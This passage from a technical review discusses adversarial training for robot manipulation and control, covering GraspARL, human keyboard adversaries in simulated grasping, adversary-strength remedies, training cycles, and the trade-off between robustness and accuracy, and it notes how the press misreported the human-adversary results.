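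The learner scored 86 percent at α = 0.5 against the adversary it had trained with, so it may have adapted to that particular opponent. The results under random disturbance are better evidence of general robustness, because the learner had not trained on random noise. The gap of 94 to 82 percent at α = 0.8 could be due to chance, since equally good policies would produce a gap that large about 6 or 7 times in 100. The gap of 92 to 38 percent at α = 1.0 is too large for chance to explain. But the ordinary policy had trained without any noise, and Jian and colleagues did not train a third policy on random noise to see whether that would have been enough without an adversary.

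Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a compromise between random and chosen disturbances. In *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, they trained a 16-joint robot hand to keep rotating an object after one joint stops responding properly. A program picks the joint, severity and timing of the fault at random. It picks among six kinds of fault, such as a locked joint or a delayed command, with probability proportional to the hand's recent failure rate on each. A fault that defeats the hand 60 percent of the time thus comes up six times as often as one that defeats it 10 percent of the time. This directs practice toward the hand's weaknesses without a second network, but only among faults the designers thought of.

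### A second arm in the way

For external disturbances, Jian and colleagues put two simulated arms at a table. The learner's arm had 50 steps to pick up a block and bring it to a target position, while the adversary's arm tried to stop it. They left the scaling factor α out of the formula here because they saw no reason to scale down another robot's movements.

The learner received a reward only for completing the task, which an untrained learner moving at random almost never does. Jian and colleagues therefore used hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed episodes as successes the learner can learn from. If the block ends up in the wrong place, the program stores the episode as if that place had been the target.

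The adversary found two main tricks. If the block started near the adversary's arm, the adversary reached it first and pushed it off the table. If the block started near the learner, the adversary stretched its arm across the path between the learner and the block. Sometimes it also pushed the block away after the learner had delivered it. The learner sometimes pushed the adversary's gripper aside.

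The learner succeeded about 50 percent of the time against this adversary, compared with about 30 percent for an ordinary policy trained while the other arm stood still. When the other arm moved at random, the learner succeeded in just over 64 percent of episodes, slightly less often than the ordinary policy. On the claw, training against an adversary had also helped against random noise, but here it helped only against an opponent trained to interfere, possibly because a randomly moving arm rarely gets in the way.

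### An object that moves away

In *GraspARL*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object from a moving plate while an adversarial mover learned to steer the plate away from the gripper. Earlier researchers had trained robots on hand-designed motions, such as lines and circles, and the robots coped poorly with other paths. A mover that learns to escape can generate new ones. The plate had to stay within a 30 by 90 cm area inside the arm's reach, so the mover could not win by taking the object out of range.

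The game still favoured the mover. It only had to slide and rotate the plate, and any movement away from the gripper helped it. The arm had to reach the object, align the gripper with it, close at the right moment and lift, all without knocking the object over. In a strictly zero-sum game, the mover would probably become unbeatable before the arm had learned to grasp anything, leaving the arm with no successful grasps to learn from. The mover could also learn to throw the object off the plate, since that would count as a failure for the arm.

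Wu and colleagues therefore gave the players separate rewards. The arm received 10 points for a successful lift and small rewards for having the gripper's centre inside the box-shaped outline of the object. It received small penalties for distance, delay, collisions and knocking the object off the plate. When the penalty for dropping the object was a full point, the arm sometimes did not reach for it at all. The mover's reward depended only on its distance from the gripper, with an extra penalty when the gripper came too close. The players' rewards still conflicted over distance, but the mover gained nothing from a collision or a fall. The framework drew on *AD-VAT* by Zhong et al., in which a camera-carrying tracker follows a target that tries to escape. *AD-VAT* also uses a reward that is only partly zero-sum.

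Wu and colleagues also made early training easier by starting the arm's discount factor at 0.5 and raising it to 0.96. At 0.5, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 0.1 percent of its value, so the arm at first learned little beyond moving toward the object. The same reward counts for 66 percent at 0.96, which makes preparing a grasp several steps in advance worthwhile.

### Keeping old opponents

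When the arm and the mover trained together from scratch, the arm adapted too closely to the current mover. Wu and colleagues therefore saved copies of the mover at different stages of training. They then trained the best version of the arm further against randomly chosen copies, once both players had stopped improving.

The hammer game from the first section shows why past opponents are useful. A learner that faces only pulling will grip the rubber handle. When the adversary switches to shaking, the learner moves to the balance point. When the adversary goes back to pulling, the learner returns to the handle. The cycle repeats, and the learner never settles on the safer grip. Against a pool with equal numbers of shakers and pullers, gripping the balance point earns more reward on average, so the learner stays there.

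Training against past opponents is older than GraspARL. AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, added its current version to a pool of opponents every 500 training iterations, according to *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019). *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) measured the technique's effect in simulated sumo wrestling, by training wrestlers against opponents from different parts of the training history and then matching them against each other. Humanoid wrestlers trained only against the newest opponent won 25 percent of their matches, those trained against opponents from the later half of the history won 63 percent, and those trained against opponents from the whole history won 35 percent. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the earliest humanoids, which could not stand, were useless as opponents. For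 four-legged wrestlers, which are hard to topple even when they move at random, the whole history worked best. GraspARL's earliest movers are probably more like the four-legged wrestlers, since an arm can still practise on an object that moves at random.

A learner can also train against several adversaries that all keep learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the need for this with a robot that walks east while an adversary creates wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or turns. Vinitsky and colleagues added the adversary's actions to the learner's, as Jian and colleagues did for joint disturbances, and varied mass and friction in the test. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs.

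| Simulated body | No adversary | One adversary | Three | Five | Random mass and friction in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Ant | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |

Training against a single adversary made almost no difference or did slight harm. Learners trained against one also scored badly against adversaries from other training runs, but learners trained against three did not. These findings contradict the results of RARL, which Vinitsky and colleagues suggest may have succeeded because its designers carefully chose where the adversary could push. The findings also weaken the case for the claw's 86 percent, since Jian and colleagues tested the claw only against the adversary it had trained with.

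The last column, which shows training with random variation in mass and friction but no adversary, comes closest to the comparison missing from RARL. This method did best for two of the three bodies, although it had the advantage of training on the same ranges as the test. For the half-cheetah it did much worse than training without variation, because the policy specialised in low friction and performed poorly at other levels. Random variation can thus match or beat an adversary if someone chooses the ranges well.

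### How well GraspARL worked

Wu and colleagues tested the arm in simulation on objects moving along arcs, ovals and two kinds of random path, at ten ranges of speed up to the arm's own speed. With six objects and three training runs, this came to 36,000 test episodes per method. GraspARL had a higher success rate on every kind of path and at every speed than the three other methods, which included an ordinary reinforcement learner trained on lines, sine waves and circles.

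Wu and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of the method one at a time. Removing the adversary lowered the success rate most. Removing the special rewards and making the game zero-sum again lowered it less, and mainly at high speeds, so a zero-sum mover was still better than none. This variant changed both players' rewards at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the zero-sum rule. They did not remove the pool on its own, so its contribution to GraspARL is unknown.

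The value of the adversary is also less certain than the ablation suggests. The ordinary learner practised on paths of three regular shapes, while the mover produced many kinds of path. An arm trained on random paths might have learned as much, but Wu and colleagues did not test one. Later researchers often chose random motion. In *GAP-RL*, for example, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an arm without an opponent to grasp objects moving at random speeds, and it coped with motions it had not seen in training.

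Wu and colleagues tested the arm in the real world by putting objects on a small programmable car that drove randomly across a table at about 5 cm per second, a third of the arm's speed in simulation. The arm picked up a can of meat in 4 of 5 attempts and a mustard bottle in 3 of 5. The bottle was harder because the gripper came from above and had to catch the cap. Seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 35 to 93 percent. They tested no other method for comparison, and the learned mover did not steer the car, so the test showed that the arm could work outside the simulator but not how well it would do against a real opponent.

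Tests with moving objects have since become much larger. *DynamicWAM* (2026) reports 240 real attempts per method, with targets such as a remote-controlled car and a toy rat. *DynamicVLA* by Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) reports 960 per method, with a second arm setting the objects in motion. That arm followed predefined paths so that every method would face the same conditions. An adversary that adapts to each policy would make such comparisons harder, because every policy would face a different test. Adversarial training for robot control has also largely stayed in simulation. Most of the adversarial training methods listed in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) were tested in MuJoCo, where RARL was first tested.

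GraspARL did not fix one weakness of the earlier grasping experiments. An episode ended in success as soon as the arm had raised the object a certain distance, so the mover could evade the gripper but never pull against it. An arm could therefore become very good at catching a moving can but still hold it badly.

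## People as the adversary, 2019

Three years before GraspARL, Duan and colleagues built a game with a person as the adversary. Someone at a keyboard watches a simulated Baxter robot pick up an object, then tries to push the object out of its gripper. Lerrel Pinto, who had led the 2016 experiment, was one of the five authors. The paper was a finalist for the best-paper award at the 2019 International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems.

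People had taken part in robot learning for years, but mostly as helpers who demonstrated a task or corrected the robot's mistakes. Stefanos Nikolaidis, one of the authors, told USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California engineering school where he worked, that people outside the laboratory will not always cooperate with robots. He mentioned Japanese researchers who let a robot roam a shopping complex and saw children act violently towards it several times. Since robots will meet some hostile people anyway, they could also learn from them.

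A person also needs little training as an opponent. The 2016 adversary network had to learn by trial and error which shakes and snatches work. Anyone who has carried a bottle knows that it is easier to knock loose when held at the top than in the middle, and can use this from the first episode. Duan and colleagues therefore expected people to be better adversaries than a learned adversary, and tested this directly.

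### One outcome per grasp

Each episode consists of a grasp and, if the grasp works, an attack. The learner's network receives a camera image and chooses a grasp, which the simulator carries out. The person sees the object in the gripper and pushes. The learner then receives the reward

r = G − α × H

where G is 1 if the robot has grasped the object and 0 if it has not, H is 1 if the person then gets the object out and 0 otherwise, and α is the adversary weight from 2016. There are three possible outcomes. The table compares their rewards with the training target of the 2016 experiment, in which a network predicted how likely each attack was to succeed.

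| Outcome | Reward, 2019 | Training target, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The grasp fails | 0 | 0 |
| The grasp holds and the attack fails | 1 | 1 − α × highest predicted chance |
| The grasp holds and the attack succeeds | 1 − α | 1 − α × highest predicted chance |

The two lower rows of the 2016 column are the same because the target depended only on the prediction. In 2019, the learner received only the outcome of each attempt. If the adversary's prediction was correct, the average reward over very many attempts would still equal the average target.

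The 2019 learner is not affected by an adversary's mistaken predictions, but with few attempts, the outcomes it learns from can be a matter of luck. Suppose a person dislodges grip A 60 percent of the time and grip B 20 percent of the time. After five attacks on each, there is about a one in seven chance that A will have survived at least as often as B, and the learner would then have no reason to prefer B.

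Luck matters less if the adversary is competent. Someone who always finds the push that breaks grip A will win nearly every time, so one or two episodes are enough to learn a good deal about that grip.

The person can also see how the object sits in the gripper after the lift, which the 2016 network could not.

### Ten minutes at the keyboard

Twenty-five people took part, five for each of five objects: a bottle, a stick, a T-shaped piece, a half-nut and a round nut. They could press a key to push the object up, down, left, right, inward or outward, always with the same strength.

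Fixing the strength let either side win. Nikolaidis told USC Viterbi that if a person just broke the gripper, the robot would fail continuously and never learn. If the person always wins or never wins, every grasp that lifts the object gets the same reward, so the robot can't tell firm grasps from loose ones.

Training with one participant lasted 45 episodes and took about 10 minutes, compared with 11,000 attempts in the adversarial phases of 2016. So little practice could have an effect because Duan and colleagues initialised the network with Pinto and Gupta's self-supervised method. The network could already grasp, and the participants were adjusting it for only one object.

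Even so, the pace limits how much data people can contribute. At 45 episodes in 10 minutes, one person would need about 185 hours to produce a data set of 50,000 attempts. A simulated adversary can run overnight, and on many computers at once. A human adversary is therefore useful mainly where a few dozen well-chosen attacks help more than thousands of simulated ones.

Duan and colleagues did not tell the participants that the robot was learning. Someone who knew this might start teaching the robot, for instance by leaving a sensible-looking grasp alone, instead of trying to win. One participant began to help the robot anyway.

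The reward does not change when a person comes to sympathise with the robot and starts helping it. If a push meant to help leaves the object in the gripper, H is 0 and the learner receives the full reward, as if the grasp had withstood a real attack. The label is then as weak as the old force-sensor label, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from a label produced by a real attack. A learned adversary has other faults, but not this one. Any method that relies on people as adversaries must either check that they are still attacking or accept that some of the labels will overrate the grasp.

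The participants also tended to push in the same direction throughout the session. They often won in the early episodes, but the robot withstood more of their pushes as training went on. As with a learned adversary, the robot may have found firmer grasps, or only grasps that resist pushes from that direction.

### What the pushes taught

Duan and colleagues tested each trained network in 50 episodes with random disturbances, which the 2016 experiment had not done. For comparison, they also trained two networks per object, one against a simulated adversary and one with no adversary. The table gives the average success rates over the five objects, in percent. The last column is the second rate divided by the first, which estimates the share of picked-up objects that stayed in the gripper.

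| Trained against | Without disturbance | With random disturbance | Share of grasped objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 67.2 | 47.2 | 70 |
| A simulated adversary | 59.2 | 46.8 | 79 |
| No adversary | 47.2 | 26.4 | 56 |

The first hypothesis was that a robot trained against a person would do better than one trained on its own. The results supported this, as the robot trained against a person scored about 20 points higher both with and without disturbance. As in 2016, training against attacks also improved grasping when there was no disturbance.

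Duan and colleagues cautioned readers about this result because their analysis found interaction effects, meaning that the benefit of the human adversary depended on the object. An average over five objects can then mislead, since it may combine a large gain on one object with little or no gain on another.

Networks trained without an adversary performed very differently from object to object. Under disturbance, the robot lost most of the sticks it had grasped but hardly any of the half-nuts. Across the other three objects, its success rate averaged about 49 percent without disturbance and 26 percent with it. Training with an adversary can do little to improve the robot's hold on a half-nut, because a grasp that picks one up is usually firm already, but it may help the robot pick up half-nuts more often.

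The results did not support the second hypothesis, that people would train the robot better than the simulated adversary would. Under disturbance, the averages were nearly equal, at 47.2 and 46.8 percent. On three of the five objects (the T-shape, the half-nut and the round nut), the network trained against the simulated adversary did better under disturbance than the average of the five networks trained against people.

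Without disturbance, people led by 8 points. The test episodes are not independent, because those with the simulated adversary come from just five training runs and those with the participants come from 25. If they were all independent, chance would produce a gap that large only 1 or 2 times in 100. But if repeated training runs on the same object differed by a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 5 points. A lead of 8 points could then easily be luck, while a lead of 20 could not. Duan and colleagues measured how much the results varied from person to person, but they ran each of the other two methods only once per object, so they could not measure how much those results varied between runs.

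The last column of the table shows that the robot trained against the simulated adversary kept 79 percent of what it picked up when pushed at random, while the robot trained against people kept 70 percent. The robot trained against people made up the difference by picking up more. This is a little surprising, because if people had taught the robot mainly to hold on, one would expect its grasps to survive random pushes more often than any others. The difference may again be chance, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that people are better judges of a stable grasp.

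### The stick and the bottle

Two of the objects show when a person's knowledge should matter. A stick in a parallel-jaw gripper slips only along its own axis, which a person sees at once. The fingers block pushes across the stick from either side, so an adversary that does not know the right direction wastes most of its attacks, and the learner gets full rewards for poor grips.

Almost any push will dislodge a badly held bottle. A simulated adversary can therefore succeed almost immediately without learning anything specific to bottles, and it soon gives the learner much the same rewards as a person would. The simulated adversary led on the other three objects, so people could have been ahead under disturbance only on the stick and the bottle. If this explanation is right, their advantage should be larger on the stick.

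When the grip is bad, pushes across the stick can probably dislodge it, as well as pushes along it. At most two of the six push directions could run along the stick, so if each test push came from a random direction, a stick that slipped only lengthwise should have survived at least two-thirds of the pushes. The robot trained without an adversary kept hold of the stick only about a third of the time, so some of its grips must also have failed under other pushes, perhaps because the stick turned between the fingers.

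The choice of test also affects the comparison. Random disturbances often miss the one weakness that a person would target, so they only partly measure the improvement in a learner that has corrected it. An adversary from outside the training, such as a new participant, would have attacked that weakness every time. Duan and colleagues did not run such a test, which might have shown a clearer difference between the two kinds of training, in favor of either one.

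They also did not train a robot against random pushes, a comparison missing from the 2016 work too. For the bottle, training against random pushes might have worked as well as training against a person, since the direction of the push hardly matters. It would presumably have worked less well for the stick.

### Two hundred episodes against one of the authors

Human adversaries produced a stronger result in a second, much smaller experiment. Duan and colleagues trained a single network on several objects together, with one of the authors playing the adversary for 200 episodes. This network succeeded in 52 percent of tests without disturbance and 34 percent with it, compared with 28 and 22 percent for the network trained against the simulated adversary.

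Human adversaries might do better relative to learned ones when there are several objects, because each object needs a different attack. A learned adversary must work out all of these attacks from the same small number of episodes, while a person already has the relevant knowledge for every object. The experiment also gave the human adversary more time than any participant had, so the learner had more opportunity to benefit.

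But the person was an author, who knew that the system was learning and how its rewards worked, and presumably hoped that it would do well. None of the 25 participants was in that position. An expert adversary may well be much better than a casual one, but a run with one expert cannot show how people in general compare with a program.

A single training run on each side also cannot show how much the result would vary if repeated. If each percentage comes from 50 test episodes, as in the main experiment, chance would produce a gap like the one without disturbance (52 versus 28 percent) about 1 or 2 times in 100, and a gap like the one with disturbance (34 versus 22 percent) about 18 times in 100. Neither figure includes variation between training runs. The gap without disturbance is suggestive, but the gap with disturbance is weak evidence, although holding on under disturbance was the skill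 the adversary was supposed to teach.

### When people attack a walking robot

Later evidence from a different task favours the learned adversary. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a network to make a simulated four-legged robot fall over, then tested whether people could do the same. The robot had to walk straight ahead on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. Participants could use joysticks to push its body with up to 100 newtons along each of two horizontal axes and to override its sideways and turning commands within set limits.

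One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to try to make the robot fall, and three succeeded. The robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds against these three, compared with 1.38 seconds against the learned adversary, which also caused more violent falls. To keep the contest fair, Shi and colleagues withheld the robot's joint readings from the learned adversary and let it change its attack only five times a second, about as fast as a person can move a joystick.

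The match was not completely even, because the network had trained against this controller and the volunteers had five minutes to learn how it behaved. Still, 97 of the volunteers failed even though they understood robots.

Attacking a walking robot takes different skills from attacking a grasp. In Duan and colleagues' game, the person looked at an object at rest in a gripper and picked one of six directions, a decision that everyday experience helps with. The walking robot keeps recovering, so an attacker has to build up the attack over several steps and time each push to catch the robot off balance, which few people have any experience of doing. Random pushes did even worse than the volunteers. Shi and colleagues tried four standard kinds, and none caused a fall in 1,000 trials.

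The two studies also measured different things. Shi and colleagues compared how quickly people and a network could defeat a finished controller, while Duan and colleagues compared how well a robot grasps after training against each. The adversary that defeats a controller faster may not be better for training, because a learner that loses too often has little to learn from.

The evidence doesn't show that people are better adversaries in general. They may have an edge when they can make only a few attacks and can use common sense about objects to find the weak spot. A learned adversary does better against a moving robot when it has time to practise.

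### How the press told it

News coverage in 2019 and 2020 gave a different impression. A USC Viterbi release of 6 November 2019 reported success rates of 52 percent with a human adversary, 28 percent with a simulated one and 26.5 percent with a "human collaborator". The first two figures come from the run in which an author was the adversary. The release did not mention this, or that the experiment with 25 participants had ended in a near tie under disturbance.

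The third figure, 26.5 percent, is harder to trace. Duan and colleagues' paper, last revised in December 2020, contains neither that rate nor a condition in which a person collaborated with the robot. The closest figure is 26.4 percent, the average for robots that trained alone and then faced random disturbances. If that is the source, the comparison with 52 percent is wrong in three ways. It compares a test without disturbances to tests with them, and a network trained on several objects to networks trained on one. It also misdescribes robots that trained alone as having had a human partner. The comparison would then not show whether robots learn more from opponents than from helpers, a question that Duan and colleagues did not study.

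USC Viterbi concluded that robots learn best from "flesh-and-blood adversaries". *Odd But Interesting Training Method For Robotic Systems*, an article in the trade magazine Electronics For You, repeated the figures for the adversary and the collaborator and said the research had "proved" the point. The study supports a more modest conclusion, that ten minutes of attacks by a person made a simulated robot's grasps considerably better than practice alone did, and that a simulated adversary did about as well as the person under disturbance.

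In the release, Nikolaidis described the work as the first robot learning effort to use adversarial human users, and Hackaday's *It Turns Out Robots Need Tough Love Too* (2020) repeated the claim. It may well be right. People had disturbed robots' grasps to train them before 2019, but they did so as teachers rather than adversaries.

Other reports confused who had done what. Food Manufacturing's *Robots Learn from Being Bullied* wrongly said that the USC team had watched children kick and punch a robot in a mall. Japanese researchers, whom Nikolaidis had cited, made those observations. The headline also suggests physical contact, but USC Viterbi had clearly explained that the robot existed only in a computer simulation and that people attacked it by pressing keys.

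### Hands on a real gripper

Nikolaidis hoped in 2019 to have the system working on a real robot arm within a year. Neither his group nor any other appears to have since published a study in which people physically attack a real robot's grasp and the robot learns from whether it kept the object, though several studies come close.

The oldest of them, *Iterative Learning of Grasp Adaptation through Human Corrections*, predates the human adversarial games. Sauser, Argall and colleagues taught the hand of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, to adjust its grip when something moves the object it is holding. The teacher first posed the hand by remote control, then pressed on its fingertips while it held the object to show which other positions would still keep contact.

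The robot's fingertips have touch sensors, and during the correction these register the teacher's hand as well as the object. Any physical adversary would cause the same problem. Sauser and colleagues had the robot repeat the sequence of hand positions with nobody touching it, and trained only on the sensor readings from the repeat. After further rounds of correction, the hand adapted over a wider range, moved more smoothly and kept contact better when someone disturbed the object. The robot could learn where to put its fingers from the teacher's pressure, whereas in an adversarial game it would have learned from the pressure only that its grip was not good enough.

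The nearest case after 2019 is *Learning Robust Grasping Strategy Through Tactile Sensing and Adaption Skill* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used a real two-fingered gripper with 16 touch electrodes on each fingertip. During data collection, a person pulled or pressed on the held object, or poured water into it to make it heavier, while an expert controlled the gripper by hand and tightened it as needed. A network trained on 1,200 such trials with 12 objects learned to predict from the touch readings how far the expert would have moved the fingers.

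In tests on seven objects, the adjustments let the gripper support between 31 and 79 percent more weight. For a wine bottle, the limit rose from 149 to 214 grams. People physically attacked a real grasp, and the attacks produced training data, but Hu and colleagues trained the network to imitate the expert, with no reward for withstanding a pull or penalty for losing the object. The network also learned to resist disturbances by changing its grip as they happened, whereas Duan and colleagues' robot had to choose a good grasp in advance.

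More often, people have attacked real robots only after training, as a test. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), experimenters forced the gripper open mid-task or made it drop an object, and the robot picked the object up again and continued. The researchers credit this ability to the robot's own exploration during training, not to any attacks. *RL-100* (2025) reports an average success rate of 96 percent while people dragged, pushed or tapped the objects, or twisted them against the robot as it tried to unscrew something.

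Such tests can reveal weaknesses that ordinary ones miss. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compared methods in 15 trials per task and found that a high success rate under the original conditions did not guarantee robustness. The researchers' method still succeeded in 12 of 15 trials at picking up a spoon that a person moved or that had fallen into the bowl. Its success rate at hanging up a decorative knot dropped by 47 percent under disturbance, mainly because the gripper reached the knot and then failed to close. An adversary in training would have penalised that failure repeatedly, but here it appeared only in the final tests.

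There are practical reasons to leave people out of the training. In the simulator, every push had the same strength, the program could immediately determine who had won, and the next episode could begin with the object back in place. A person pulling at a real gripper doesn't always pull equally hard, so the same grasp may earn a reward one time and not the next. Someone also has to fetch the object whenever it falls, and the person's fingers could get caught in the gripper.

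*HyperSim* (2026) avoids these difficulties by keeping the adversary in the simulator and using a person only for the test. It trained π0, a generalist policy (a single model that can control a robot across many tasks), partly on simulated episodes with an adversary. A human operator then abruptly changed the state of the target object while the policy was running. The policy succeeded on its first attempt in 60 percent of these tests, compared with 25 percent when its simulated data had contained no adversary.

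## When training against an adversary fails or costs performance

Training against an adversary can also leave a robot performing worse than ordinary training would. Researchers who built the grasping games tried to keep the two sides evenly matched. Pinto and colleagues weakened Baxter's grip, Duan and colleagues fixed the strength of each push, and Wu and colleagues gave the mover no reward for making the arm drop things. Other researchers have studied what happens when one side gains the advantage, mostly with simulated cars, pendulums and walking robots.

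### An adversary that always wins

An adversary with the easier job may win every time and leave the learner with nothing to learn from, as Wu and colleagues' moving plate illustrated. A learner that still succeeds occasionally may become overcautious, like a walking robot that always moves as if something were about to hit it.

The simplest remedy is to bring the adversary in later. In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) trained a simulated car to brake behind another car that the adversary drove. Learning slowed when the adversary interfered too early, so the learner first practised alone for 200,000 steps. They also required the leading car to start at a safe distance so that the task was solvable.

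Wang and colleagues compared two adversaries for training a braking system. One was a network rewarded for lowering the system's reward, as in RARL. The other was a search program that looked for starting positions and accelerations that would make the system break a written rule, such as never colliding. Across 28,037 test scenarios based on recorded motorway traffic, the system collided in 4.59 percent after training without an adversary, 2.70 percent after training against the network and 0.015 percent after training against the search program. Wang and colleagues think the network looked for situations that kept the reward low, which were not necessarily dangerous.

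An adversary introduced late in training can still make the task impossible. In an example from *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the learner has to merge onto a motorway while the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. After about 20 rounds of training, the zero-sum adversary had learned to block the lane every time, and the learner always drove into the end of the ramp.

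Their remedy gives the adversary credit for leaving the task solvable:

adversary's reward = w × (−learner's return) + (1 − w) × best possible return

The return is the total reward of an episode, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The best possible return is unknown, so a third network, the oracle, estimates it by training in the conditions the adversary creates. The next table applies the formula to an invented grasping game, with ten tries against each attack.

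| Attack | Learner holds on | Best grip holds on | Adversary's reward, w = 1 | Adversary's reward, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent pull | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sideways shake | 4 | 10 | −4 | +3 |
| Gentle tap | 9 | 10 | −9 | +0.5 |

At w = 1, the zero-sum game, the adversary chooses the violent pull, and the learner can learn nothing from it. At w = 0.5, it chooses the sideways shake, which a better grip would withstand. As the learner gets better at withstanding the shake, the adversary earns less reward for it and has to look for another weakness.

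With w at 0.5, the learner in the merging task got through by entering the middle lane and moving straight on to the far one. In a second task, a simulated spacecraft had to land while the adversary delayed its commands. Landings were most robust with w at 0.4 and 0.5. At 0.6 and 1 the learner became overcautious, and at 0 it did not become robust because the adversary had no incentive to make landing difficult. The useful range was narrow, although Huang and colleagues describe a way to adjust w automatically that did about as well.

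An adversary can also harm training by attacking constantly. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, argue that a robot under constant attack learns to move defensively instead of correcting its particular weaknesses. Their adversary disturbs a humanoid's sensor readings and motor commands. It chooses at every step whether to attack, and receives a fixed penalty each time it does. In one sequence it left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked just as the robot was about to climb stairs.

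As the permitted attacks grew stronger, robots trained against this selective adversary lost less of their undisturbed performance than robots trained against one that attacked constantly. Constant attacks reduced undisturbed performance more than random disturbances did. The penalty for each attack also needed tuning, because when it was too high, the adversary attacked too rarely to teach the robot anything.

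Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, restrain the adversary by dividing what it achieves by the force it uses. The adversary maximises

total cost to the learner ÷ total squared force

while the learner simply keeps its own cost low. Doubling every push multiplies the squared force by four, so it pays only if the learner's cost more than quadruples. The idea comes from robust control, where engineers rate a controller by how much it amplifies a disturbance. Taken literally, the ratio also favours pushes close to zero, since the learner incurs some cost even when nothing disturbs it, so some of the benefit may come from gentler training.

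The method's advantage over RARL depended on the task. When the task was to balance two linked poles on a cart, a constant sideways force of 4 units made the learner fall in 8 percent of episodes, compared with 54 to 100 percent for RARL and four other methods. With a single pole, which is easier to balance, the method did no better than RARL. Lee and Lee conclude that restraining the adversary helps most on tasks where an unrestrained one would do the most damage.

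### Opponents that chase each other

Even an evenly matched adversary can keep the learner switching back and forth between grips, as in the hammer game. That game had one safer grip the learner could settle on, but a made-up game like rock-paper-scissors, with three grips and three attacks, has none. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each grip survives.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
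|---|---|---|---|
| Grip A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Grip B | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Grip C | 100 | 50 | 0 |

If the learner uses grip A, the adversary learns attack 1. The learner then switches to grip C, the adversary to attack 3, the learner to grip B, the adversary to attack 2, and the learner back to grip A. Each switch improves that side's results against its current opponent, yet the learner ends up where it began. If training stops just after the learner has found grip C, the robot holds the object every time against attack 1 but always loses to attack 3. Choosing among the grips at random would hold the object half the time against any attack, but the learner never reaches that strategy when the two sides take turns switching to their best replies.

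The learner and adversary can still cycle when they are neural networks, which change by small steps instead of jumping from one grip to another. Suppose the learner controls a number x and the adversary a number y, and the learner's reward is x × y, which the adversary tries to lower. They take turns: the learner adds y to x, then the adversary subtracts the new x from y. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the pair moves to (1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (1, 0). They circle forever around (0, 0), the point where neither side could gain by moving, and smaller steps slow the circling but don't end it.

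One remedy is to keep a pool of past opponents, as Wu and colleagues did with their movers. Huang and colleagues instead change the learner's update. They treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The learner is the leader, since engineers finish a policy before it faces real conditions. An ordinary update is based on how the reward would change if the learner changed its policy and the adversary did not. Their update also estimates how the adversary would respond and how much that response would reduce the learner's reward.

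On the landing task, with w fixed at 0.5, this update made training steadier than two ordinary ways of alternating, and the results varied less between training runs. However, it requires more computation because it uses a table of second derivatives whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters. For a network with a million parameters, the table would have a trillion entries. Huang and colleagues used small networks and left faster approximations for future work.

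### Robots that became safer and less useful

Even when training converges, the robot may perform its ordinary task worse. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) states this problem bluntly. In the paper, a wheeled robot followed a person at a distance of about a metre. One network detected gestures in the camera images that switched the robot on and off, and another mapped laser scanner readings to one of seven movements.

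Adversarial training of the camera network meant finding the small change to each image that raised the network's error most, then training on the changed image. With changes of up to one step out of 255 in each colour value, the robot misread two gestures over seven test scenarios, the same number as with ordinary training. With changes of up to two steps, which are still too small for a person to see, it misread 18.

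The laser network was not allowed to drive forward when something was less than 20 cm ahead. Lechner and colleagues trained it on the worst readings covered by this safety rule, using three increasingly strict versions of the rule. At level 1, the rule applied when three neighbouring beams detected an obstacle, and at level 2 one beam was enough. Level 3 also covered a wider range of readings from the other beams.

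| Safety rule in training | Correct movements on held-out scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without a rule completed every scenario, but Lechner and colleagues could construct readings that made it choose to drive forward with a large object 10 cm away. The networks trained with a rule provably never did that. At levels 1 and 2 they failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covered, which suggests that they also applied the prohibition to scans where moving was safe. There were only seven scenarios, but the score fell at every level.

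In a follow-up study, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested whether newer methods had removed this tradeoff. They trained 456 models for simulated driving, gesture recognition and the person-following task, using larger networks, newer architectures and improved forms of adversarial training. In the driving task, most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 runs in familiar seasons without leaving the road, but no network trained against the strongest attacks could drive safely.

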